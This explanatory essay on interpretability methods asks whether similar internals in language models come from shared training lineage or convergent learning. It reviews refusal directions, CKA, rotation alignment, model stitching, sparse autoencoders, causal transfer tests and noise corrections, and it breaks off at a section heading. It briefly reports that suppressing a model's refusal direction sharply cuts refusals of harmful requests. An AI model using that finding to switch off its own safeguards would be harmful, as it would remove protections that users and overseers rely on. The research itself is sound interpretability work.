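# Experimental designs for separating shared training lineage from convergent learning in language models

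## Two explanations for similar language models and what each predicts

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Each of its layers turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat each list as a vector, an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Vectors for related inputs tend to point in similar directions. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, the vector for "dog" is close to those for "pet" and "furry" and farther from the one for "molasses". A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's upcoming response, that the model represents internally. Many features seem to vary along a single direction in this space,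 so that, for example, moving the activations in one direction makes the model treat a sentence as more truthful or more cheerful.

Developers build a chat assistant in stages. In pretraining, a network starts with random weights and learns to predict the next word in a very large corpus, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer or decline questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first through supervised training on example conversations (chat-tuning), then through training that rewards the answers people or other models prefer. To reduce the need for human-written examples, developers can use distillation, in which a student model learns from an existing teacher model's text (hard labels) or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word (soft labels).

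Assistants that went through these stages at different companies often have similar internals, and refusal is the best-known case. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, from Alibaba's Qwen, 01.AI's Yi, Google's Gemma, and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. In each model, they found a single direction that governs refusal by taking the difference between the average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Strengthening this direction made the models refuse even harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga. When the researchers suppressed it, the models refused harmful requests much less often.

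Later work complicates this finding. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals into 11 kinds and reports a distinct direction for each, plus a common core. In the three models that *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compares, a single direction captures 73.5 to 79.7% of the refusals of harmful requests. The share is lower for mistaken refusals of harmless requests, by 32.8 points in the Llama model but only 4.3 and 6.2 points in the others. Arditi and colleagues also did not test whether the directions share a geometry across models. They found a direction with the same function in each model's own activation space, which is weaker evidence that the models are related than a shared geometry would be.

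Language models from companies that do not train their models together can still share a feature, and there are two possible explanations. Under shared lineage, the models may have inherited the feature from a common ancestor. Under convergent learning, each model may have acquired it independently because all of them face the same world, language, task or architecture. Biologists have the same problem when one mutation appears in two species. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) explains that calling the mutation convergent requires both the shared trait and a family tree that places the species too far apart for common descent to explain it. For language models, that tree is usually missing or incomplete.

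### What models can inherit

Language models inherit most directly through their starting weights, because a model fine-tuned from a published one begins with everything that model learned. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps this descent among about two million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Models one generation apart have more similar attributes than models two generations apart, though the study does not compare activations. Siblings, which are fine-tuned from the same parent, resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. This is because fine-tuning tends to change them all in the same way, so convergence can also happen within a family.

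Shared training documents are harder to track. Developers draw on overlapping parts of the web, and *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that for today's large models "complete independence of training data is unattainable". When researchers call two large models "independently trained", they usually mean that the models have different architectures, objectives and data pipelines, though their data sources may still overlap.

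The last channel is training on a teacher model's outputs. A case study in *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 32-billion-parameter student trained on Claude's step-by-step records of programming work. The student adopted the teacher's full vocabulary of actions, but its successful runs shared only about a fifth of the teacher's tool signatures, and its failed runs shared nearly as many, so it copied the details only loosely. A model can also have two parents. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) audits descendants of DeepSeek-R1 that got their weights from Qwen's mathematics models and part of their training text from R1. Teacher outputs can enter training data unnoticed too, as chatbot-written pages in a web corpus.

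### What models can learn separately

Two corpora that share no documents still describe the same world in the same language. A model that predicts either corpus well needs to associate "dog" with "bark", and it may also need some representation of a person refusing to help with a crime, since such scenes are common in writing.

The task further limits how much models can differ. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), an easy goal has many structurally different solutions and a hard one has few, so systems that solve a hard task end up resembling each other. Its standard example is that the early layers of image-recognition networks develop filters much like the response patterns of neurons in the visual cortex, though the two share no training history. Chat assistants also share a task, since nearly every developer wants one that helps with ordinary requests and declines dangerous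 ones.

Shared architecture and a shared tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the pieces a model reads) could also make models similar, but the evidence is mixed. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two models arrange the same inputs from 0 to 1. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. One interpretation is that training makes models less similar, and that the remaining similarity comes from common architecture and data statistics. But in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, untrained models showed almost no similarity on a measure based on displacements within the activation space. The two results may not conflict, since they use different measures. Interpreting a similarity score therefore requires knowing how untrained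 models of the same design score on the same measure.

### Where the convergence claim comes from

The phrase "convergent learning" goes back to a paper on image recognition. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks with the same architecture on the same ImageNet photographs, changing only the random starting weights. All four reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers recorded how strongly each unit (an artificial neuron or filter) responded across the validation images, then looked for the unit in another network whose responses correlated best with it. The share of units with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Some features appeared in every network and others did not. Part of the mismatch arose because small groups of units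 in two networks often spanned the same subspace even though the individual units differed.

The result from Li and colleagues is weak evidence for independent discovery. Their four networks shared an architecture, a task and a training set of photographs, and under the strict definition of lineage, that training set counts as a common ancestor. The experiment ruled out only shared starting weights as a source of the similarity, and the paper listed different architectures and different subsets of the data as future work. According to Quanta Magazine, models that grow alike on different data are better evidence of a common world behind the data, because models that grow alike on the same data may only be getting better at the quirks of that dataset.

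Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made the much larger claim. They proposed that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as text or images) are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's cave, with training data as the shadows on the wall. They offered three pressures toward convergence. More tasks leave fewer representations that can serve them all; larger models are more likely to contain the best solution; and deep networks lean toward simple fits. They also worked out an idealized case. Suppose a model learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs, and suppose every observation corresponds to exactly one event in the world. Then the similarity that the model assigns to observations a and b approaches

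log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ] + a constant,

where P(a | b) is the probability of meeting a near b. This quantity depends only on which events occur together, so it is the same whether the model sees pictures or words. The argument fails where its assumption fails, and they say so: a caption does not contain everything in a picture.

Huh and colleagues gave two kinds of evidence. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. And the better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of Wikipedia captions matched a vision model's arrangement of the corresponding pictures. They measured this match by finding each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model and counting the overlap. The best score was about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and chance gives about 0.01. They left open whether this is strong agreement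 with noise or weak agreement with much left to explain. They also conceded that fashions in the research community and the available hardware push developers toward similar designs. Similarity produced this way is strictly convergence, since no weights, documents or outputs pass between the models, but it would reveal little about reality.

### The dispute since

Critics have mostly questioned the measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that CKA can rise even when models are unrelated. The expected score grows with the width of the activation space relative to the number of test items, and picking the best-matching pair of layers inflates it further, especially for deep models. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and counted only the similarity that exceeded the shuffled scores.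 After this correction, the correlation between CKA and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are near each other and found little evidence for a common global geometry, a result that "refines rather than refutes" the hypothesis. This does less damage to the original case than it might seem, because Huh and colleagues had relied on neighbours and had themselves seen only a very weak trend with CKA, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out.

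*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) challenges the nearest-neighbour test used to compare models. The original test used only 1,024 captioned pictures, so two models could pick the same neighbour because nothing closer was available. With 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, many of them newer, and found that those with higher scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks no longer matched vision models any better.

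In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute parts of both critiques. An item's ten nearest neighbours lie much closer to it among millions of items than among a thousand, so at least some of the collapse reflects a stricter test of similarity. Correcting for the maximum over layers can also erase a trend. For the first Llama models, the correction changed a correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85, whereas at a fixed layer the trend kept its sign. They regard global convergence as an open question, which seems right.

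Most of this debate concerns similarity between image and text models. The similarity of language models to one another is fairly well established, but its cause is unsettled. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the test set, pairs of models within one modality stayed similar, with overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. Six language models from several families ordered the captions within each category almost identically (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). Koepke and colleagues expect broad agreement from "overlapping internet data" alone. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* lists separating the effects of shared data from those of shared world structure as an open problem at scale.

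### Cutting one path at a time

The world shapes what people write, and developers collect some of that writing into a corpus. Pretraining on this corpus turns a set of random weights into a base model. Post-training on data written partly by people and partly by a teacher model then turns the base model into an assistant. The architecture and tokenizer affect both stages of training. Any similarity between two finished models beyond chance must come from a factor their histories share. An experiment makes the models differ in one of these shared factors, keeps the others the same, and measures how the similarity changes.

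*Double Trouble* (2026) tests whether learning a second language changes how a small model (310 million weights) represents English. A bilingual model might differ from an English-only one because it was trained on less English, for longer, or on different documents. No single comparison rules out all three explanations. If both models get 1,500 steps of English, the bilingual one trains for 3,000 steps in total and the English-only one for 1,500. If both train for 3,000 steps, the English-only model gets twice as much English. So the researchers ran both comparisons, each once with the same English documents and once with non-overlapping ones, and kept the architecture and training recipe the same.

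The predictions below follow from the same logic. "Floor" means the similarity between two models of the same design that have nothing relevant in common.

| What the two models no longer have in common | Prediction if lineage through this channel is the cause | Prediction if convergent learning is the cause | What still connects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (disjoint corpora from one source) | Similarity falls toward the floor | Little change | Language, genre and period of the texts; task; architecture |
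| Documents and their source (another period, genre or invented world) | Falls at least as far | Holds for features that any text would teach, falls for those tied to the source | Task; architecture |
| Starting weights (a new seed, or another base model) | Falls | Holds, once the comparison allows for rotated activation spaces | Documents, teacher and post-training data, if these stay fixed |
| Teacher | Each student's features follow its own teacher | Students of different teachers stay about as similar as before | Base model; prompts; task |
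| Post-training data (same base model) | Refusal and other post-training features diverge | They reappear in much the same form | Everything from pretraining |
| Architecture and tokenizer | Little change | Falls if common design was the cause, holds if world or task was | Documents; teacher; task |

Several rows are easy to misinterpret. Training on disjoint halves of one web crawl removes shared documents but keeps the common source, so any remaining similarity could still reflect the habits of web writers in one decade. Changing the architecture also changes the starting weights, because the old ones no longer fit, so the comparison pair must already have different starting weights. In the row on post-training data, the common base model is a shared ancestor. If refusal reappears there, it may build on what the models inherited from that base, and ruling this out requires a second base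 model with a separate history.

Nothing obliges the answer to fall wholly on one side. A refusal direction could owe its existence to the task and its exact orientation to a common base model. The useful quantity is therefore how much similarity survives each cut:

surviving share = (similarity after the cut − floor) / (similarity before the cut − floor).

As an invented example, if cutting one lineage channel lowers similarity from 0.80 to 0.65 and the floor is 0.20, then 0.45 / 0.60, or 75%, of the similarity above the floor remains. Convergence accounts for at most that share, because other lineage channels may still be open. The losses from separate cuts also may not add up to the loss from cutting the same channels together. If two models learned refusal from both the same web pages and the same teacher, they could still learn it from one source after the other was replaced. Each cut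 alone would leave the similarity almost intact, which could be mistaken for evidence of convergence. A design that cuts one channel at a time therefore also needs a run that cuts every lineage channel together.

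## Measuring whether two models share a feature

To work out how much similarity survives a cut, an experimenter first needs a similarity score. For a feature such as refusal, the obvious candidate is the cosine between the refusal direction in one model and the refusal direction in the other. The cosine of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite ways. Within one model this works well. Between two models it usually means nothing, because each model has its own coordinate system.

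Two models that started from different weights will tend to have a cosine near zero between their feature directions, whether or not they share the feature. For example, a hypothetical model A has two-dimensional activations and represents refusal along (1, 0). Rotating all its activations by 90 degrees and adjusting the later weights to undo the rotation produces model B. B answers every request exactly as A does, but its refusal direction is (0, 1), so the cosine between the two directions is 0. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and which rotation a model ends up with depends largely on its random starting weights. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05. If the two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, the cosine is undefined.

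In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) show how much similarity between models can be missed by comparing them one dimension at a time. They trained an image-recognition network several times on the same photographs with different seeds, then measured how much of the information each dimension records about an image recurs in the same dimension of another run. This reliability, which is 1 for perfect repetition, was 0.003. It rose to 0.813 after they rotated the runs into alignment. They fitted the rotation on half of the test images and measured reliability on the other half, so overfitting could not inflate the result.

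Two models share a coordinate system when one is a fine-tuned copy of the other, or when both come from the same base model, because fine-tuning starts from the inherited coordinates. Raw cosine similarity is then a valid way to compare their features. A high raw cosine between two released models therefore suggests inherited weights, but a low one is not evidence against convergent learning.

### Rotating one model onto the other

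If an unknown rotation separates two models, an experimenter can estimate it. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* does so for 44 image and language models. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Feed both models the same inputs and collect the activations in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input.
2. Reduce both to the same number of dimensions by keeping the directions along which the activations vary most.
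3. Rescale each matrix so that every remaining direction has equal variance (whitening). Otherwise a few large directions dominate every later comparison.
4. Find the rotation or reflection R that minimises ‖XR − Y‖. The solution is R = UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ.
5. Keep R fixed and compare the two models on inputs that played no part in steps 2 to 4.

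The study used 10,000 matched items for fitting and another 10,000 for testing. It then compared displacements, the vectors from one input to another. The score for inputs i and j is cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ), where a and b are the two models' aligned activations. This is the closest legitimate substitute for a cosine between refusal directions, because a refusal direction is itself a displacement, from the average harmless request to the average harmful one. Among the 19 language models, displacements between captions scored 0.73 on average, and displacements between concepts, such as from "cat" to "dog", scored 0.91.

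These scores depend on the preparation. For example, using 20 dimensions instead of 500 raises the caption score for language models from 0.73 to 0.84. An experiment that compares similarity before and after a cut therefore has to choose the number of dimensions in advance and use it for both measurements.

Different kinds of shared lineage affect similarity scores differently. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* compared an image model with its original version as it was fine-tuned. The direct cosine between their activations on the same input changed by less than 0.05, while displacement similarity in the deep layers fell from 1.0 to 0.72. Distillation that copied only the relations among a teacher's activations raised displacement similarity to the teacher from 0.48 to 0.74, and the direct cosine stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. An experiment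 that measures only one of these scores could miss one kind of lineage.

### Comparing arrangements instead of coordinates

CKA avoids the rotation problem because it never matches one model's coordinates with the other's. X and Y again hold the activations of two models on the same n inputs, and their widths may differ. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

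where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A more intuitive calculation gives the same number. XXᵀ is an n-by-n table of how similar each pair of inputs is inside the first model, and YYᵀ is the same table for the second. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, each read as one long list. Rotating the second model replaces Y with YR, and since RRᵀ is the identity, YR(YR)ᵀ equals YYᵀ and the score does not change. Multiplying all activations by a constant has no effect either.

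CKA has the drawback of scoring the whole space at once. It weights each direction by the square of its variance, so a direction with a tenth of the variance of another counts a hundredth as much. Two models could represent the topic and length of every request similarly but refusal quite differently, and the difference would barely lower their CKA score. It helps to choose inputs that vary mainly in the feature of interest, such as requests on the same topic, some of which the models decline and some of which they answer.

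A high CKA also doesn't show that two models behave alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* compared 14 chat models on 800 reasoning problems. CKA between pairs of models was 0.951 on problems they answered differently and 0.906 on problems they answered the same way. It was 0.875 in layers before the point where a simple classifier could tell whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in later layers. A single CKA value for a pair of models averages over such differences.

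The Mantel correlation applies the same idea to a set of related directions. Suppose an experimenter has separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in each of two models. Cosines are meaningful within a model, so the experimenter computes the cosine between every pair of directions in each model, which gives 55 numbers per model. The Mantel correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. It is high when the same kinds of refusal lie close together in both models, for example when "weapons" is close to "drugs" and far from "privacy" in both. Rotating either space does not change it. The usual significance test does not apply because each direction enters ten of the 55 numbers, so they are not independent. The experimenter instead shuffles the names of the kinds in one model many times, recomputes the correlation each time, and checks how often a shuffled value reaches the real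 one.

The Mantel correlation can be high for uninteresting reasons. If the prompts for weapons and drugs share vocabulary, any model that represents words will place the directions for those two kinds close together. The correlation also doesn't measure how similar the directions are overall, because adding the same amount to every cosine leaves it unchanged. It could therefore be perfect between a model with one general refusal direction and a model with 11 loosely related ones.

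### Learning a map between two models

Model stitching replaces the rotation with a more flexible map that training can adjust. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned maps of the form

h_B ≈ h_A P + b,

where h_A and h_B are the activations of two models on the same text, P is a matrix and b a vector. They trained one map in each direction and minimised the squared error of both, plus a penalty when a trip to the other model and back did not return the original activation. They worked with pairs of different sizes from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families.

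The test of each map was to run the first layers of one model, apply the map, run the later layers of the other model, and measure the loss on next-word prediction (lower is better). The hybrid that started in the small GPT-2 model and ended in the medium one had a loss of 3.08, almost the same as the small model's 3.07, while the medium model's loss was 2.77. For Gemma, the hybrid's loss was 3.28, worse than both the 2-billion-weight model (2.52) and the 9-billion-weight one (2.36), so that map lost information.

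A direction v in the first model maps to vP in the second, rescaled to unit length. The offset b cancels because a direction is a difference between two points.

A more flexible map between two models' representations is more likely to find similarity that isn't there. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* tested this on synthetic data with known similarity. When the true value was 0.1, a pure rotation gave 0.093 and an unrestricted linear map gave 0.151. When the true value was 0.9, the linear map gave 0.907. The inflation was larger at low similarity, where an experimenter most needs to tell a small shared component from none. Fitting the map on few inputs makes false positives more likely. A linear map between two 2,000-dimensional spaces has four million parameters, and if it is fitted on fewer than 2,000 inputs, it can generally match any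 set of targets exactly, even when the pairs are shuffled. The safe course is to fit the map on a large body of neutral text, test it on prompts about the feature, and repeat both steps with shuffled pairs.

False negatives are also possible. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps on general internet text and left text in chat format for later work. Refusal occurs mostly in chat format, so a map like theirs could fail on a refusal feature even if both models have it.

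Their results also cannot separate lineage from convergence, because the models in each pair had the same training data and tokenizer. The results show that the method works on closely related models, but a convergence experiment would have to apply it to pairs with different training data and tokenizers.

### Matching features from sparse autoencoders

All the methods so far start from a direction or a whole space that the experimenter chose. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without being told which ones to find. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as the sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

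x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + c,

where each dᵢ is a dictionary direction, c is a constant vector, and fᵢ(x) measures how strongly feature i is active. Nearly all the fᵢ are zero for any given input. An experimenter trains one autoencoder per model, records when each feature is active on the same text, and pairs the features whose activity correlates best. No shared coordinate system is necessary, since the comparison uses patterns of activity. Models with different tokenizers cut text differently, though, so the experimenter has to compare activity over whole words or sentences.

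Chen and colleagues used a stricter score. They multiplied each feature's activity by its direct contribution to the word that actually came next, then correlated this product across the two models. They also had another language model rewrite sentences to keep the structure but change the content, and used the results to sort GPT-2's features into those for structure and those for meaning. Features for structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features for meaning split into a group that transferred very well and a group that hardly transferred, a difference that an average over all features would have hidden.

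Picking the best match among many candidates produces some agreement by chance. With 32,768 candidates and 1,000 test tokens, the highest of that many purely random correlations is about 0.13, and it is higher for features that are rarely active. Two autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds can also learn different dictionaries, and a concept that has one entry in one dictionary can have several in another. An experimenter should therefore also match two autoencoders from the same model. If only 60% of their features match, a 50% match rate between two different models is close to the best possible.

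### Testing for the same causal effect

A feature can be present in two models and matter in only one. *Convergence Without Understanding* trained a linear classifier on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly. When applied to another model, the classifier was right 66% of the time. But removing the corresponding part of the activations changed only 1.5% of the answers, or 5.5% in a looser version of the test. The classifier could read information about correctness from the activations, but that information had little effect on the answers.

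Causal tests transfer a direction from one model to another and check whether it has the same effect there. Chen and colleagues tested directions that control response language. They used 100 pairs of sentences to compute a direction that separates English from another language in one Gemma model, then mapped it into a second Gemma model. They strengthened the mapped direction while the second model answered 163 prompts, none of which asked for a particular language. On average, this made the model answer in the target language much more often. Results for individual languages clustered at the extremes. For some, the mapped direction worked about as well as one computed in the second model, and for others it barely worked. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

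Measuring the transferred direction's effect requires two comparisons. The first is with a direction computed in the receiving model itself, which gives the best achievable effect. The second is with a random direction of the same strength, since any large enough push changes a model's output. In an invented example, the receiving model's own direction produces the target language in 80% of answers, the random one in 5% and the transferred one in 50%. After subtracting the random baseline, the transferred direction recovers (50 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 60%, of the effect of the receiving model's own direction.

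Experimenters can also test for a shared refusal feature by reading activations, without changing the model's behaviour. They map the refusal direction from one model into another and check whether activations along it separate the requests that the second model declines from those it answers. This is weaker than a causal test, because a direction that tracks refusal may not produce it. Failure is hard to interpret in both versions, because the feature may be absent, the map may be poor, or the experimenter may have picked the wrong layer.

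### Where the floor lies

The surviving share from the previous section subtracts a floor, and untrained models are a natural source for it because they have a common design but have learned nothing. The two 2026 studies that tested untrained models found very different floors, a high one on CKA (0.864, against 0.612 for trained models) and one close to zero on displacement similarity. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, untrained models also had a larger share of nearest neighbours in common than trained models (0.592 against 0.435), so the high floor is not specific to CKA.

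Differences between the measures probably explain most of the disagreement. An untrained network ignores meaning but still produces similar activations for questions that share many words, and CKA and neighbour overlap both register this similarity. The displacement score is stricter because it gives minor directions the same weight as major ones and requires a rotation fitted on some inputs to work on others. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* reports a similar contrast, with untrained networks scoring near 0 on the displacement score and near the maximum on a control measure. The control compares the offset between two models on one input with their offset on another. It reaches 0.87 to 0.96 because it mostly reflects the distance between the models' average activations.

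Neither result fully settles the matter. The displacement study did not compute CKA or neighbour overlap. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports a value of 0.612 for trained models, which is oddly low given that the same models score 0.897 on hard problems, 0.830 on easy ones and 0.944 in the middle layers. The comparison with untrained models may depend on which layers enter the average. Computing both measures layer by layer on one set of models would show how much of the conflict remains.

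A floor applies only to the measure, inputs and layers used to compute it, so experimenters cannot borrow one from another study. A high floor can also make a measure unusable. Suppose a cut lowers CKA between two trained models from 0.612 to 0.50. With a floor of 0.864, the surviving share is (0.50 − 0.864) / (0.612 − 0.864), or 144%, which is meaningless. The calculation requires a measure on which trained models score clearly higher than untrained ones.

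The right baseline also depends on the question. With 800 problems and five neighbours each, two models that picked neighbours at random would agree on less than 1% of them, while untrained networks agree on 59%. Shuffling shows how much agreement chance produces, and untrained models show how much shared design and wording add. Estimating how similar two trained models would be without any relevant shared lineage requires a third baseline, models trained on unrelated material.

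### Controls for labels, wording and seeds

Shuffling the labels tests whether an analysis would find structure even where there is none. The experimenter randomly reassigns which prompts count as harmful and which as harmless, then repeats every step, including any search for the best layer. A baseline that leaves out the search is too low, so Gröger and colleagues corrected for the search. Shuffling alone can still understate what a trivial strategy achieves. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, the classifier with shuffled labels was right 55% of the time, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. The transferred classifier's 66% is eleven points above the shuffled baseline but only about three points above always guessing the more common outcome.

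Surface wording is a harder problem, because it can change a direction inside a single model. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) estimated concept directions from native Hausa and Yoruba writing and from translated texts on the same topics. The median cosine with the native direction was 0.338 for human translations, 0.398 for machine translations and 0.756 for native text translated into English and back. In Vicidomini's *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a final full stop rotated a truth direction by more than 60 degrees, although the arrangement of its categories largely survived.

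When two models receive the same prompts, some of their agreement may come from the prompts rather than from a shared feature. To avoid this, an experimenter should build at least two sets of prompts for the feature, with different authors, templates and vocabulary, and estimate the feature's direction in each model from a different set. Harmful and harmless requests should match in length, topic and grammar. An experimenter can also test the embedding layer, where a model has only looked up its input tokens. If the feature already separates the prompts there, the prompts differ in their words.

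Training the same model with several random seeds shows how much of a difference between models is due to chance in training. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) trained ten copies of each image network, varying only the starting weights and data order, and measured the network's reliability as the average correlation over all 45 pairs of copies. Researchers outside the developer cannot do this for released language models. They can only vary the prompts, which leaves out the variation between training runs and makes the models look more reproducible than they are.

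### Ceilings and the correction for noise

Two noisy measurements of the same thing cannot agree perfectly. If reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that would recur on repetition, classical test theory gives

observed agreement = true agreement × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

Dividing the observed agreement between two models by a ceiling corrects for measurement noise. The ceiling is the square root of the product of the models' reliabilities, which is the agreement they would show if they were identical in the respect measured. Suppose the observed Mantel correlation is 0.70, and repeated measurements give reliabilities of 0.80 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The ceiling is √(0.80 × 0.90) = √0.72 ≈ 0.85, and the corrected agreement is 0.70 / 0.85 ≈ 0.82. Of the 0.30 gap between the observed correlation and 1, about 0.18 is a real difference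 between the models and about 0.12 is noise.

When repeated runs are unavailable, the experimenter can split the prompts into two halves, compute the result from each, and correlate the halves. Because each half has only half the data, their correlation r understates the reliability of the full set, which the Spearman–Brown formula estimates as 2r / (1 + r). *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which studied how irrelevant context changes models' answers, found a correlation of 0.60 between halves for its least reliable model on one benchmark, which gives a corrected reliability of 1.20 / 1.60 = 0.75. Different models' patterns of change hardly correlated, and with reliabilities that high, noise could not explain the lack of correlation.

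The correction assumes that the two measurements have independent errors, but comparisons between models easily violate this assumption. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, agreement was higher than the formula predicted from the reliabilities in all 15 comparisons with back-translated text, probably because the texts shared content. When Li and Ni simulated two scores computed from the same training runs, errors correlated at 0.3 raised the estimated agreement by 0.15. Using different prompts and seeds for the two sides of a comparison guards against correlated errors.

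The correction also fails when reliability is low, because it divides by a number near zero. An observed correlation of 0.15 with estimated reliabilities of 0.05 and 0.10 becomes 0.15 / √(0.05 × 0.10), or about 2.1, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. Li and Ni correlated two measures of how hard a photograph is to classify, separately within each of 100 classes, with two seeds each. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in 70 classes, and the largest value was about 24,000. Li and Ni also proved that the expected squared error of the corrected value is infinite even when the reliabilities are estimated from separate seeds.

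One remedy is to correct a correlation for measurement noise only when a significance test shows that both reliabilities are above zero, and to use the upper end of each reliability's confidence range in the divisor, which makes the correction smaller. Otherwise, the uncorrected value is reported and labeled as such. In simulations with 50 items and reliabilities of 0.2, the rule left the value uncorrected in 87% of runs. With 500 items, it cut the squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. A Mantel correlation over 11 kinds of refusal uses 55 cosines that are not independent, so it is at the small-sample end, where the correction often does harm. Reporting the raw value beside the corrected one lets readers judge the correction. CKA is not the kind of correlation between two noisy scores that the formula assumes, so the CKA between two seeds of the same model is a safer ceiling.

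Noise can look like a lineage effect. Suppose the true agreement between two models is 0.80 whether they train on shared or separate documents, and the floor is 0. With shared documents, each model has a reliability of 0.90, so the observed agreement is 0.72. With separate documents, each model trains on half as much text and its reliability falls to 0.70, so the observed agreement is 0.56. This is 78% of the earlier value, and the missing 22% looks like the contribution of shared documents although the models are as similar as before. The experimenter has to measure reliability again after every such change.

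### What outputs can tell about internals

Activations are available only for models whose weights are public. Researchers can compare the outputs of closed models, but similar outputs do not guarantee similar internal representations (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*).

They considered models that assign a probability to each possible next word y after a text x through

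p(y | x) ∝ exp( f(x) · g(y) ),

where f(x) is the model's final activation and g(y) a vector for the word. Language models have this form. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every text and word, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, then a known theorem guarantees that a linear map turns one model's final activations into the other's. In that case outputs settle the question, up to a linear map.

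Nielsen and colleagues proved that the guarantee no longer holds when the probabilities are only nearly the same. Two models could, for example, both group texts into clusters, each close to the vector of the word that should follow, but arrange the clusters in a different order. Both models predict the right word, but they rank different words second because each cluster has different neighbours. Lengthening all the word vectors moves the right word's probability towards 1 in both models and the other words' probabilities towards 0, so the outputs become almost identical while the arrangements stay as different as before. In their simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 cut the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from 0.89 to 0.0001. A similarity score that equals 1 when a linear map connects two models stayed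 at or below 0.001 throughout.

The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not how often training produces them. In one experiment, researchers trained the same image classifier twice. One run placed trucks between cars and ships, the other between cars and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the similarity score was 0.55. This result is weaker than the theorem because the classifiers performed equally well but did not give nearly equal probabilities (the divergence between them was about 1.1). The classifiers also had only two dimensions in which to arrange their classes, and in other experiments wider networks ended up more similar. The theory covers only the last layer's activations and the word vectors, not the middle layers, where researchers usually look for refusal.

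Nielsen and colleagues also constructed a distance between two models' outputs that does bound the difference between their internal representations. It uses log probabilities, so it gives weight to the unlikely words that ordinary divergence ignores. The bound is loose and is informative only when the distance is below 1/(2M), where M is the number of dimensions. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, that threshold is about 0.0001. Even their two-dimensional image classifiers were too far apart for the bound to apply.

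Two assistants that decline the same requests in the same words may do so through different internal features. Matching text can be evidence that one model trained on the other's answers, but it cannot show that the two share a refusal direction. An experimenter who can see only outputs can learn more from the probabilities of many possible next words, including unlikely ones, than from the text alone.

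## What comparisons of released models can show

The experiment that needs the least computing power involves no training. An experimenter collects released models with documented histories, scores how similar each pair is on some feature, and checks whether pairs with a common ancestor score higher than pairs without one. The measurements can run on a single laptop, as Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) showed with five models in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*. It is harder to work out which pairs have a common ancestor, and to find pairs with and without one that differ in little else.

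### Building a lineage table

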